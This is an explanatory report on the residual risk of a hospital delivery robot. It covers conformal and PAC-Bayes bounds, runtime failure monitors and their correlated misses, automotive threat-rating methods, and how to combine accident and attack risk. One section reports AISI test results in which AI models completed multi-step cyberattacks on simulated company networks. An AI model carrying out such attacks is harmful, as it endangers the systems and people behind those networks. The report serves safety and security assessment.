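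The bound covers the average over randomly drawn policies, but a hospital would probably install one fixed network. It also covers only new environments from the same source as the training ones. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), a review, treats how developers generate their data as central to a meaningful guarantee. Data from the first hospital's corridors can't support a bound for the second hospital unless both count as draws from a wider population of hospitals, and two is a very small sample.

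A robustness certificate covers every disturbance in a stated set, however unlikely. For example, engineers might prove that a network still detects a wheelchair in a particular image if the brightness of every pixel changes by up to 2% (an invented figure), whether by chance or through deliberate manipulation. The proof does not extend to glare, which changes pixels by far more, or to a wheelchair that the network missed in the original image. It also does not give the probability that real disturbances will stay within the set.

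*Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries* (2021) combines the two guarantees into a PAC-Bayes bound on cost in new environments. The bound holds for any disturbance in a fixed set. If disturbances fell outside that set on 1% of missions, the failure probability could exceed the bound by up to one percentage point, under the second transfer rule.

### Monitors that watch for failure

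Since none of these guarantees covers everything the robot may meet, engineers often add a runtime monitor, which checks the system during use and intervenes when something seems wrong. The monitor in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) takes the same inputs as the learned component, predicts the risk from that component's output, and can switch to another system or restrict what the machine does. A monitor reduces risk but sometimes misses failures, and the fraction it misses is its miss rate.

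Many monitors use conformal prediction to set their alarm threshold, but the guarantee usually limits false alarms, not misses. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) calibrates its alarm on 19 successful runs of each task. With α at 5%, the threshold is the highest score among the 19, and a new successful run has at most a 5% chance of setting off the alarm. Measuring the miss rate requires failed runs, and the researchers recorded 10 on the real robot for each type of failure. Even if a monitor caught all 10, its true miss rate for that type could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

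An alarm may also come too late to help. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) counts a failed run as caught if the monitor flags it at any point, and reports the delay separately. The hospital should count a failure as caught only if the alarm leaves the robot enough time to stop before it hits someone.

Monitors can also perform worse when conditions change. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested one on a real robot arm with new objects, clutter and different lighting. The monitor was scored by F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct, averaged over a range of thresholds. When the policy π₀ controlled the arm, the monitor scored 0.41, while always predicting failure would have scored 0.73. Adding deliberately altered scenes and instructions to the monitor's training and calibration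 raised its score to 0.54, still below the 0.73 baseline. With a related policy, π₀-FAST, the same change raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for always predicting failure.

### Why the two failure rates can't simply be multiplied

The policy and the monitor often fail in the same conditions, so multiplying the policy's failure rate by the monitor's miss rate can understate how often both fail together. If the robot fails to slow for someone in 1 of 1,000 missions and the monitor misses 1 dangerous situation in 100, both would fail together once in 100,000 missions only if their failures were independent. In the following invented example, low sun blinds the camera they both use.

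| Conditions | Share of missions | Policy fails | Monitor would miss it | Both fail, per 100,000 missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 1% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2 | 25 |
| Everything else | 99% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 | 0.25 |
| All missions | 100% | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100 | about 25 |

Two software channels can fail together 25 times as often as multiplying their average failure probabilities would predict. Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, study pairs of channels in which either one can prevent a failure. They assume that nobody can be certain the channels fail independently, and ask what an assessor can claim with only partial confidence that joint failures are no more frequent than independence would imply.

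Giving the monitor its own sensor removes one shared cause of failure but doesn't make its failures independent of the controller's. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) simulated a car whose learned controller drove using a camera, while a conventional monitor used laser measurements to decide when to brake. They saved the controller at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 test scenarios. To measure the monitor's effect, they replayed each trip and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a crash.

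In normal traffic, the monitor prevented 76% of the first controller's crashes but only 57% of the last one's, even though the monitor had not changed. The last controller had learned to avoid many of the dangers that the monitor handled well, and a larger share of the remaining dangers were ones the monitor could not handle either.

With twice as many vehicles on the road, the fifth controller on its own crashed 26% less often than the second, but with the monitor it crashed 18% more often. Averaged over all traffic levels, the fifth controller with the monitor crashed 0.174 times per kilometre in the simulation. An engineer who had measured the monitor's effect on the second controller and assumed the same effect on the fifth would have predicted 0.107.

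These cars crashed far more often than any real product could, and the monitor in this set-up could prevent crashes but never cause them. Terrosi and colleagues say the result proves that a better controller can make the whole car less safe, but they do not use it to estimate how often that happens.

### What retraining does to the evidence

Engineers could record images at the glass walkway and retrain the network on them. The robot would probably handle the walkway better, but the data from the 60,000 missions would then describe an earlier version of the network. With conventional software, engineers can examine a change and argue that it can't affect braking. Terrosi and colleagues note that training leaves no documentation to support such an argument. Retraining that improves performance on glass may also introduce a new error with crutches.

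The other evidence needs redoing as well. The retrained network makes different prediction errors, so the hospital has to recalculate its conformal threshold. Engineers have to recalculate any PAC-Bayes bound for the new policy, using a prior chosen before anyone saw the walkway images, and prove any robustness certificate again for the new network. They also have to measure the monitor's miss rate with the new version, which is why Terrosi and colleagues call for a joint assessment of controller and monitor after every change to the learned part.

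The hospital can keep its counts of how often each situation occurs, as long as the new version doesn't change how people behave around the robot. It can also still test the new version on old camera footage, except footage used in retraining, where the system may do well only because it has memorized the footage.

Conservative Bayesian inference lets the hospital carry over part of the old record if it can justify its confidence that the new version is no worse. That confidence must apply to the robot and its monitor together. In the simulation with extra vehicles, the fifth controller was safer than the second, but the car as a whole was not safer with it, so comparing only the controllers would have misled an engineer.

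## Why security risk resists a probability

The hospital's figures so far assume that nobody is trying to misuse the robot. Someone could injure a patient by raising its speed limit over the hospital's wireless network, and the hospital has no figure for how likely that is. Carmakers have the same problem, and their standard procedure for it gives each threat a risk value from 1 to 5. These values only rank the threats and don't measure the size of the risk.

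### From asset to risk value

ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, is the standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) explains the standard's steps using a car's brakes as an example.

Analysts first list the assets, which are anything of value that an attack could compromise, such as the messages that control the brakes. For each asset, they ask what would happen if it lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. One damage scenario is that the brake messages lose their integrity and the car might then brake hard at high speed and cause a collision. A threat scenario is the cause of the loss of integrity, such as someone sending false brake messages. An attack path is a sequence of steps that would carry out the threat, and one threat can have several.

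The analysts rate the damage scenario's impact on road users' safety, finances, privacy or use of the vehicle as negligible, moderate, major or severe. They also rate attack feasibility, which is how easily an attacker could carry out a path, from very low to high. A threat with several paths normally takes the feasibility rating of the easiest one. The analysts then combine impact and feasibility into the risk value, often using a table called a risk matrix.

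They then decide whether to avoid the risk by removing its source, reduce it with a control, share it (through insurance, for example) or retain it. If they retain it, they record their reasons and assumptions. To find the residual security risk, they rate the same paths again with the controls in place.

### One path for the delivery robot

The procedure for road vehicles can be adapted to a hospital robot. In *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0*, Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson (2021) present a risk model that follows the standard and say it would suit medical devices and industrial systems after minor adjustments.

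Suppose the asset is the robot's speed limit, whose integrity must be protected. In the damage scenario, the robot hits a patient at well above walking pace, and the hospital rates the impact as severe. In the threat scenario, someone raises the limit without permission, and the attack path runs through the wireless network.

The standard lets analysts choose how to rate feasibility and offers three methods as examples. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) describes the most detailed one, which gives points for five kinds of effort. A total of 0 to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The hospital's control makes the robot accept a new speed limit only if it carries a valid digital signature and the robot is docked for maintenance. The points in this table come from the standard's example, and the hospital's choice of levels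 is invented.

| Factor | Before the control | After the control |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | up to a week (1) | up to six months (17) |
| Expertise | proficient (3) | expert (6) |
| Knowledge of the robot | restricted (3) | restricted (3) |
| Window of opportunity | easy (1) | moderate (4) |
| Equipment | standard (0) | standard (0) |
| Total | 8 | 30 |
| Attack feasibility | high | very low |
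| Impact | severe | severe |
| Risk value | 5 | 2 |

The risk values come from the standard's example matrix, which gives 5 for severe impact with high feasibility (*Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, 2025) and 2 for severe impact with very low feasibility. Lautenbach and colleagues consider a value of 1 or 2 acceptable in most cases, so the hospital could retain the remaining risk.

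### A rank, not a probability

The drop from 5 to 2 means that this threat has moved down the hospital's list, not that an attack is now 60% less likely. How far it moves depends on the scoring method.

HEAVENS 2.0 leaves out the time needed, scores the other four factors from 0 (hardest for the attacker) to 3 (easiest), and divides the total by the maximum of 12. With equal weights, the robot scores 0.75 (medium feasibility) before the control and 0.58 (low) after it. The HEAVENS matrix then gives risk values of 5 and 4, so the control barely changes the risk, although it made the risk acceptable under the other method. An older automotive method, EVITA, gives 10 points instead of 17 for an attack that takes up to six months, so the protected robot scores 23 instead of 30 and falls into the second-lowest feasibility class instead of the lowest.

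Ratings from the standard's own example methods differ even more. One method is based only on how close the attacker has to get, and it rates every attack that requires physical access as very low. Another multiplies together four scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a widely used scale for software flaws, and then multiplies the result by 8.22. A physical attack can score at most 0.91, and anything up to 1.05 counts as very low. Breier and Hou point out that a fleet-wide secret key behind an open maintenance port therefore gets the same rating as one locked inside a tested security chip. With the five-factor method, they found that a single type of hardware attack could get any of the four ratings, depending on who the attacker was and what others had already published.

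Even if everyone used the same method, the rating would measure only the effort an attack takes. A probability would also depend on how many people want to attack the robot and how often they try.

Ratings also combine differently from probabilities. If ten independent attack paths each had a 1% chance of succeeding within a year, the chance that at least one succeeded would be nearly 10%. But a threat takes the rating of its easiest path, so a threat with ten paths rated very low is still rated very low.

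### How attackers differ from chance failures

The statistical bounds on injuries assume that the robot's future work will resemble its past missions. An attacker can break that assumption by choosing what the robot encounters. If the perception network misses a person in one image out of a million (an invented figure), this may hardly matter in ordinary use, but an attacker who found such an image could show it to the robot every time. A robustness certificate protects against this only for changes within the set it covers.

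Attackers also respond to defences. Once the robot checks signatures, they may look for an easier way in. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, notes that a weakness may go unused because another route is easier. A lack of attacks on one part of a system is therefore poor evidence that the part is strong, and closing the easier route may start attacks on that part.

An attack that works on one robot often works on every robot with the same software, so failures that would otherwise be spread over years can happen at once. In February 2026, the engineer Sammy Azdoufal was building his own remote control for a DJI Romo robot vacuum when he found that he could reach about 6,700 of the machines around the world. He could see floor plans and live video and fully control the robots, according to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot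 Vacuums*. He reported the flaw to DJI, which released updates to fix it, but some concerns remained at the time, including a way to view video without the security PIN.

The flaw was in the access controls on DJI's servers, so it exposed thousands of machines at once. The company had been selling the vacuums only since the autumn of 2025. Even if all 6,700 had run without incident until February, counting them as 6,700 independent tests would have been a serious mistake.

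### What observation can show

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that a successful attack proves a system is insecure, but no observation can prove that it is secure. Even a long period without a successful attack proves nothing about the future, because the attack may not have happened yet.

The same asymmetry affects claims about defences. A successful attack shows that a set of defences is insufficient, but no observation can show that a particular defence is unnecessary, because nobody can observe that a system is secure without it. New information can therefore add a defence to the list of necessary ones but never remove one. Herley used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but this doesn't disprove the advice to use a longer one.

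Claims that a defence merely improves security can be just as hard to refute. If people with and without the defence fare equally well, its supporters can reply that it only helps in a serious attack, which hasn't happened yet. There may also be too few attacks to compare. If an attack affects one user in a million each year, a study would probably have to follow millions of users for several years to detect any benefit, which a hospital with 50 robots could not do.

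Herley's asymmetry is sound, but it doesn't by itself rule out a probability. No number of missions can prove that the robot will never injure anyone either, yet the rule of three still turns a clean record into a bound on the injury rate. His proof also depends on leaving the time period open, since events could refute a claim such as "Nobody will take control of one of our robots in 2027." The hospital lacks a good reason to expect next year's attackers to behave like last year's, so it can't use a clean record as it would for accidents. Herley thinks probabilities can still be very useful in practice. He points out that adapting usually requires effort or money from attackers, so a model can include realistic limits on their knowledge and resources.

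Mathematical proof doesn't remove the difficulty, because only observation can show whether a proof's assumptions hold in the real world (Herley and van Oorschot, *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*). For example, researchers proved that seL4, the small core of an operating system, keeps information confidential. The proof took 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code. Four years later, the Spectre vulnerability showed that secrets could leak through small differences in processing time, which the proof had not covered. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) uses this case to show that people sometimes recognise a necessary security property only after someone has violated it.

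The other main objection is that attempts to quantify security have a poor record. In *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), Verendel surveyed methods published between 1981 and 2008 and found that the validity of most was unclear. Researchers had rarely compared the methods with each other or with real data. They had borrowed many assumptions from other fields, such as reliability theory and economics, with little evidence that these held for security.

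That is a strong reason to distrust an unvalidated number, but it doesn't show that a valid one is impossible, and a survey that ends in 2008 doesn't cover later methods. The same criticism applies to ratings. A hospital that replaces an untested probability with an untested rating of "very low" avoids false precision, but its judgement may be no better.

Published attacks can at least show whether analysts are looking in the right places. Breier and Hou examined ten attacks on car components. Seven involved a mechanism for debugging, programming, starting up, diagnosing or updating the component, while only four included an attack on a cryptographic computation. An analyst focused mainly on broken encryption would have missed much of what these attacks exploited. But researchers choose what to attack and what to publish, so the ten cases don't show how often criminals use each method.

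### What can be measured

Herley suggests stating the conditions under which a defence should make a visible difference, so that a test can prove the claim wrong. The hospital might claim that a professional tester with a week's access to the wireless network can't raise the robot's speed limit. A single success would disprove this. If five testers fail, the hospital has evidence about people with similar skills and time, but not about a team that spends six months trying.

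The time a successful tester needs is a useful measurement. If the first tester needed two days and another needed nine after the hospital added a control (invented figures), the control may have increased the effort required. But the second tester may have been less skilled, so the hospital would get a fairer comparison by assigning several testers at random to the old and new versions.

Time to detect is also measurable. The hospital could stage 20 harmless intrusions without warning the staff who monitor the network. If the staff notice 18 within an hour and miss the other two entirely (again, invented figures), the hospital can act on that result, though it may not apply to an intruder who hides more carefully than the testers did.

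To measure time to patch, the hospital can count the days each robot runs with a known flaw. If it updates 25 robots after 3 days and the other 25 after 20 days, the fleet has been exposed for 25 × 3 + 25 × 20, or 575 robot-days. Updating all 50 after 3 days would reduce that to 150. The count starts when the hospital learns of the flaw, so it leaves out any time when only an attacker knew.

Some forecasts for known flaws are real probabilities. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, published by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, estimates the chance that someone will exploit a published software flaw within the next 30 days. These forecasts are testable, since attackers should exploit about one in ten of the flaws given a 10% chance. The estimate covers exploitation anywhere, though, and a hospital may be more or less attractive than the average target. It also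 doesn't cover unpublished flaws.

These measurements can guide spending and show whether defences are improving, but they can't be multiplied together to give a yearly probability of injury. The hospital still doesn't know how many undiscovered flaws the robot has or how often capable people will look for them.

### Improving claims through counterexamples

Böhme proposes treating every security claim as provisional. He argues that people must assume any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws. They may not know every property the system needs, may define a known property too narrowly, or may rely on assumptions that an attacker can break. He compares security methods to fishing nets, which are useful even though some fish always slip through.

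His method, vulnerability-guided hardening, starts by looking for evidence that the system is insecure. When researchers find a flaw, they repair the system and improve the method that failed to catch it, then look for the next flaw. Suppose a tester finds that the robot accepts an old speed setting because its signature is still valid. The hospital's supplier would fix the robot, then add a check for expired settings to its review procedure for every product.

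Böhme's argument is partly a reply to Herley and van Oorschot, who stress the gap between what a proof establishes and what happens in the real world. Böhme agrees that no proof is guaranteed to hold for a real system, but he thinks each counterexample can bring the formal model closer to the real system.

The method gives the hospital a sensible way to respond when a flaw is found, but it does not measure how many flaws remain. A long gap between discoveries could mean that few flaws remain or that the testers have run out of ideas. The method also does not solve Herley's problem of accumulating defences, because a counterexample can show that a defence is missing but not that an existing one is unnecessary.

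### Why a feasibility rating needs a date

A feasibility rating can become wrong without any change to the system. The score counts the time needed to discover the weakness, which other attackers can skip once someone publishes a method. Breier and Hou give the example of a hardware attack on a component without special protection. The first attacker's effort scores 27 points, which makes the feasibility very low, but someone who follows the published method on their own component scores 11, which makes it high.

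The delivery robot's rating could change in the same way. If someone published a way around the signature check, an attacker might need only a week (1), proficient skills (3), public information (0), access during maintenance (4) and standard equipment (0). The total would be 8, the same as before the hospital added the check, and the risk value would return to 5.

Breier and Hou therefore recommend rating a hardware attack as if the attacker already had a method to follow, unless evidence shows that each unit requires fresh work. For the more serious attacks, they give no credit for a component's resistance until someone has evaluated it. They also reopen the rating when anyone publishes an attack on a related component. Vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, so methods have plenty of time to spread. These rules may overstate the risk from an attack that nobody ever publishes,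 but the hospital can correct that by paying for a test.

*Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues, 2023) similarly argues that risk analysis has to continue because both systems and attackers change. Some controls need less revision than others. A mechanical limiter that kept the robot at walking pace would reduce the impact of an attack on the speed setting, even if attackers found a new way to change that setting.

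AI models are another reason to put a date on a rating, because they may reduce the time and skill an attack requires. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. It measures the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they take a human expert. In its test set-up, that length was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

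In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which would mean almost a sixfold increase in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether these results marked the start of a faster trend.

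The institute also tested whether models could carry out longer attacks on simulated company networks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed one attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the first attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

These results come from test suites rather than tests on robots. The simulated networks had no active defences, and the models started with access to them. For the shorter tasks, AISI timed human experts on just over a third and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks were long enough to take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models completed nearly all of them, so the suite can no longer measure their limits well. AISI also restricted how much text the models could process, so the results understate what they can do when allowed to process more.

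The effect on the hospital's rating is therefore uncertain. The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, and the standard's scale gives no points for an attack that takes a day or less, so the results don't show that a model could shorten a six-month attack on the robot. A model could change the rating sooner by reducing the expertise an attack requires. If a layperson could use a model to do what now requires an expert, the robot's total would fall from 30 to 24, even if the attack still took six months. Feasibility would rise from very low to low, and the risk value from 2 to 3. The rating could also improve, because defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first.

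The hospital might record the rating as "very low in October 2026, assuming that no method has been published and that the attacker needs expert skills". It would then have to review the rating if someone publishes an attack on a similar robot, if the robot or its network changes, or if tests show that a layperson with an AI model can do the steps that were thought to need an expert.

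## Combining safety and security in one statement of residual risk

The hospital has two results for the same robot, and it can't add them together. One is a bound on harmful collisions per 100,000 missions, with a confidence level. The other is a rating of "very low" for how easily someone could raise the robot's speed limit. Patients face both dangers, so whoever approves the robot needs a statement that covers both.

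### Accident risk and attack risk

A robot is compromised when an attacker controls or has altered part of it, its data or its communications. Suppose c is the probability that the robot is compromised, r is the risk when it isn't, and h is the harm to expect when it is. Then:

total risk = (1 − c) × r + c × h ≤ r + c × h

The inequality holds because 1 − c is never more than 1. The total risk is therefore at most the accident risk (the risk without compromise) plus the attack risk (the probability of compromise times the harm it would cause).

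The accident risk can have a confidence level because it is estimated from a record of missions. No comparable record exists for c, and *The Notion of Security Risk* argues against using probability in security at all, so c usually enters the sum as an assumption or a range.

Some events are hard to classify as safety or security events. Someone who holds a misleading picture in front of the camera hasn't altered the robot, but the 60,000 invented missions provide no evidence about such tricks, so the hospital should count them as attacks. The hospital may also mistake an attack for an accident. BSI's *Integrating Functional Safety and Cybersecurity* (2025), a guide from the British standards body, warns that faults and attacks can produce the same symptoms, and that intruders may stay hidden for some time before they act.

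An attacker could corrupt the accident figures by deleting collision reports. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) includes malicious threats to evidence among the things a safety argument has to address, such as a test tool designed not to report what it finds. A confidence level for accidents therefore depends partly on the security of the accident data.

### Dividing the permitted error

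A 95% claim allows a total of 5% chance of error across all the numbers it uses. The second hospital's accident bound depends on two numbers: the injury rate at the first hospital, and the shift factor, which limits how much more common any situation is in the new building. If each were known with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one was wrong could be as high as 10%.

To keep the 95%, the hospital divides the 5% among its bounds. If α₁ to αₖ are the chances of error it allows for each:

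chance that at least one bound is wrong ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + αₖ

This holds whether or not the errors are independent. Splitting the 5% equally between two bounds gives each 2.5%. The 3 in the rule of three then becomes 3.69, and the 60,000 clean missions bound the rate at 6.1 per 100,000 with 97.5% confidence. Suppose a survey of the second hospital's corridors gives 97.5% confidence that the shift factor is at most 3 (an invented result). Multiplying the two bounds gives about 18 harmful collisions per 100,000 missions, with 95% confidence, before any attack.

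Adding more bounds doesn't raise the first one by much. If the hospital needed five bounds at 99% each, the injury rate in the calculation would rise from 6.1 to 7.7 per 100,000. With ten at 99.5%, it would be 8.8. The hospital could also use unequal shares, such as 4% for the survey and 1% for the injury rate, which would permit a smaller survey but raise the final bound to 23 per 100,000. It has to choose the shares before it sees the results so that it can't pick whichever split looks best.

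The percentages must also be of the same kind. If the 97.5% for the injury rate is a classical confidence level and the 97.5% for the shift factor is an engineer's degree of belief, the result isn't 95% confidence in either sense. The hospital could use Bayesian methods for both. If it doesn't, it should state the shift factor as a condition: if no situation is more than three times as common, the bound is 15 per 100,000 with 95% confidence. The probability of an attack should be handled the same way.

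### How much an attack could add

Suppose the second hospital plans to run 50 robots, each making 20 missions a day on 300 days a year (all figures are invented). That is 300,000 missions a year, so the target of 1 harmful collision per 100,000 missions allows 3 a year. If there is a 10% chance each year that someone takes over the whole fleet and causes 30 harmful collisions, attacks cause an average of 3 a year, which uses up the entire allowance before counting any accidents.

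Nobody can measure that 10%. Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, think a single joint measure of risk discards too much information about uncertainty. They still see a use for probability in sensitivity analysis, which checks how much a result changes when an assumption changes. The hospital could set aside 1 of its 3 permitted collisions for attacks and work out what it would have to believe about attackers for that limit to hold.

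| Harmful collisions if someone takes over the fleet | Highest yearly probability that keeps the average to 1 |
|---|---|
| 30 | 3.3% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 100% |

If attackers could cause at most one harmful collision a year whatever they did, the hospital wouldn't need to assume anything about how often they succeed. Limiting the harm may therefore be more productive than arguing about the probability. A mechanical speed limiter or a hard-wired switch that cuts power to every robot would help, but a software limit that the attacker can change would not. Guerra, Castiglione and Lupu (2025) likewise say in *Automated Identification of Safety-Critical Attacks against CPS* that developers need to show that safety properties still hold when a system is under attack or partly compromised.

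### Separate accidents and one shared cause

Two fleets can both average 3 harmful collisions a year but pose very different risks. In one, collisions happen separately and at random. The other never has an accident, but each year there is a 10% chance that an attacker takes control of it and causes 30 collisions.

| | Separate accidents | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average per year | 3 | 3 |
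| Chance of a year with none | 5% | 90% |
| Chance of 10 or more in a year | 0.1% | 10% |
| Chance of ten years with none | about 1 in 10 trillion | 35% |

The last row is the most troubling for anyone who relies on operating records. A fleet with the shared cause has a 35% chance of going ten years, or 3 million missions, without a harmful collision. The rule of three would then give a bound of 0.1 per 100,000 missions, a tenth of the true average. But the ten years amount to only ten trials, one per year, and ten clean years can't rule out a yearly probability of 26%, even if attackers never change.

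A faulty software update is also a shared cause, since it could reach all 50 robots on the same night. The hospital can limit the largest event by dividing the fleet into five groups with separate passwords and servers, so that one intrusion causes 6 collisions instead of 30. The average may also fall, depending on the attackers. If they still have a 10% chance in total of reaching any group, the average drops to 0.6 collisions a year. If they have a separate 10% chance of reaching each group, the average is still 3. All five groups would be hit in the same year only once in 100,000 years if the attacks were independent, but they would not be independent if all the groups ran software with the same flaw.

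The hospital therefore needs a limit on large events as well as on the average. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports on a seminar of safety experts who thought a purely statistical average was unlikely to be enough for self-driving vehicles. They had a different concern, that an average might hide a transfer of risk from one group of people to another, or a specific hazard that the maker knew about and left in place.

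### When a patch replaces the tested software

Engineers often can't reduce accident risk and attack risk separately, although adding the two can suggest that they can. A security patch makes compromise less likely, but it replaces the software that completed the 60,000 missions. BSI calls it a fundamental challenge that the assurance of a system with a safety role is valid only while the system stays the same, but software has to change to remain secure. BSI doesn't think anyone can effectively protect an unchanged safety system by surrounding it with security measures that adapt. Johnson and Kelly add that several major patches can arrive in less time than it takes to repeat the safety analysis.

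The hospital has to decide each time whether to install the patch now or test it first. Suppose testing takes a month, and during that month the open flaw adds a 2% chance of a takeover that causes 30 harmful collisions. Waiting then adds 0.6 collisions on average. Suppose also that an untested patch has a 5% chance of making the robots worse, and that they would cause 4 collisions before staff noticed. Patching immediately adds 0.2 collisions on average, so the hospital should patch immediately. If the flaw added only a 0.5% chance of a takeover, waiting would add 0.15, and testing first would be slightly better.

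All these figures are invented, and real ones would be judgements too, but the comparison is useful because it forces the safety and security staff to put their worries on the same scale. It also shows the value of faster tests. *Evolving Perspective of Safety, Reliability, and Security of Autonomous Systems* (Morozov, Grimstad et al., 2025) summarises a 2024 workshop whose participants called for rigorous automated testing of updates sent over a network, and for continuous checks that the updates don't compromise safety. The hospital could also keep the robots in their docks until the tests are finished, if the porters can manage without them.

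### Safety features and barriers under attack

An attacker can use a safety feature to harm the people it protects. Guidance from the University of York gives the example of false data that triggers a vehicle's emergency brake in the middle of a junction. A hospital that can stop all its robots remotely has the same problem, because an intruder might use the command to block the corridor to the operating theatres.

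Security measures can also interfere with safety. If the control panel locks after three wrong passwords, a nurse may be unable to stop the robot. The UK government's *Managing tensions between security, safety and human factors requirements analyses* (2025) warns that unmanaged conflicts like this introduce more ways for both safety and security to fail.

Attackers also make it harder to rely on several layers of protection. Bloomfield and colleagues note that defence in depth needs barriers as independent as possible, and that security considerations are likely to challenge that independence. The robot's controller and its monitor might use different sensors but receive updates from the same server, where one stolen password would disable both. The experts at the seminar reported by Troubitsyna and colleagues wanted every claim of diversity to be backed by proof that the components are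 dissimilar enough.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an attacker disables the controller during a year, and a 5% chance that the monitor fails in the same year. As with accidental failures, we can multiply the probabilities to get a 0.5% chance of both only if the two events are independent. If nobody knows how they are related, the chance of both could be anything from zero to 5%, because two events can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens.

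Li, Liu and Li (2025), in *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security*, calculate values between these extremes for connected vehicles. They use a copula, a function that combines two separate probabilities into a joint one according to how strongly the events depend on each other. One of the five types they compare, the Clayton copula, has this form for probabilities u and v:

joint probability = (u^(−θ) + v^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ)

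θ (theta) measures the dependence. The robot's joint probability approaches 0.5% as θ approaches zero, is 3.4% at θ = 1, and approaches 5% as θ becomes very large. Li and colleagues prove that the joint probability of failure rises with the dependence, and find that timely patches reduce this probability. They use mathematics and simulation rather than records of real attacks, and their model assumes that attack attempts become more frequent according to a power law. The hospital could use such a model to see how much the dependence would affect the joint probability, but it would still have to find out how strong the dependence is.

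A contact bumper wired directly to the brakes, with no network connection, would give the hospital a better argument for independence. Even then, an attacker who raised the robot's speed could make it hit someone hard before the bumper stopped it.

### Putting attackers into the safety argument

Bloomfield and colleagues call their approach security-informed safety. They took an outline safety argument for a device such as an infusion pump and asked how an attacker would affect each claim in it. The hazards stayed the same, but the original judgements of how likely they were to lead to an accident assumed that nobody was trying to cause one. For the delivery robot, hitting a patient at speed is the same hazard whether the cause is a worn sensor or an intruder.

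Much of the argument had to change. It has to include assumptions about the type of attacker and the attacker's resources. It also has to cover confidentiality, because stolen design details can help someone plan an attack, and the possibility that the delivered device differs from the one the assessors examined. Because security controls weaken over time, the equipment's permitted service life may also have to be shorter.

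The risk assessment by Bloomfield and colleagues has eight steps and builds on the existing safety analysis. Assessors add potential threats, refine their system models to account for them, and then focus on attacks with large consequences and on differences from the earlier analysis. They described this as an initial step. Bloomfield and colleagues showed where an outline argument would have to change, but they did not show that the method prevents accidents.

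Johnson and Kelly, at the University of York, propose that safety and security teams work separately but exchange specified information at agreed synchronisation points. Before installing a patch, for example, the hospital's security staff would say what it changes, and the safety staff would say which evidence it affects. Johnson and Kelly argue against merging the work into a single process. Safety engineers value openness, while security staff may have good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed safety argument can show attackers where a system is weak. Security teams also tend to be small and can't attend every safety meeting.

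Johnson (2020), in *Assuring Safety and Security*, developed this into a full framework, with one argument about how safety and security risks interact and another about how much confidence the organisation's working practices justify. In a partial evaluation using case studies, she found that it had "some utility" for modelling those interactions and finding organisational gaps. The result was modest, but *Security Informed Safety* (2025), guidance from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), uses the framework to structure a joint safety and security case.

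None of this work provides an accepted way to calculate a joint risk. The experts at the 2024 seminar agreed that the main automotive standards, including ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434, give no clear method for bringing security risks into a safety assessment. In 2025, the SCSC's Security Informed Safety Working Group was still developing guidance on evaluating risk where safety and security overlap.

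### A model statement for the robot

Until such a method exists, the second hospital can state its accident bound and its assumptions about attacks side by side. All the details here are invented.

> This statement covers delivery robots with software version 4.2, inside the hospital's two buildings but not on the glass walkway between them. The hospital claims with 95% confidence that accidents cause no more than 18 harmful collisions per 100,000 missions, assuming that no attacker controls or misleads the robots. The evidence is 60,000 missions at another hospital without a harmful collision, and a survey indicating that no situation is more than three times as common here as there. The hospital gives no confidence level for attacks. It assumes the attacker is an outsider with expert skills and access to the wireless network, but no published method to follow. It estimates that a takeover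 of all 50 robots would cause about 30 harmful collisions. If the chance of this is no more than 10% a year, attacks add at most 1 harmful collision per 100,000 missions on average, but all 30 could happen on the same day. This statement expires on 31 March 2027, or earlier if the software, routes or lighting change or if someone publishes an attack on a similar robot.

The hospital could shorten all this to "at most 19 harmful collisions per 100,000 missions". A reader would probably assume that the confidence level applied to the whole figure, although part of it depends on a guess about attackers. A manager who wanted to send the robots across the walkway, or an engineer about to install version 4.3, would have no warning that the figure would not apply after the change.

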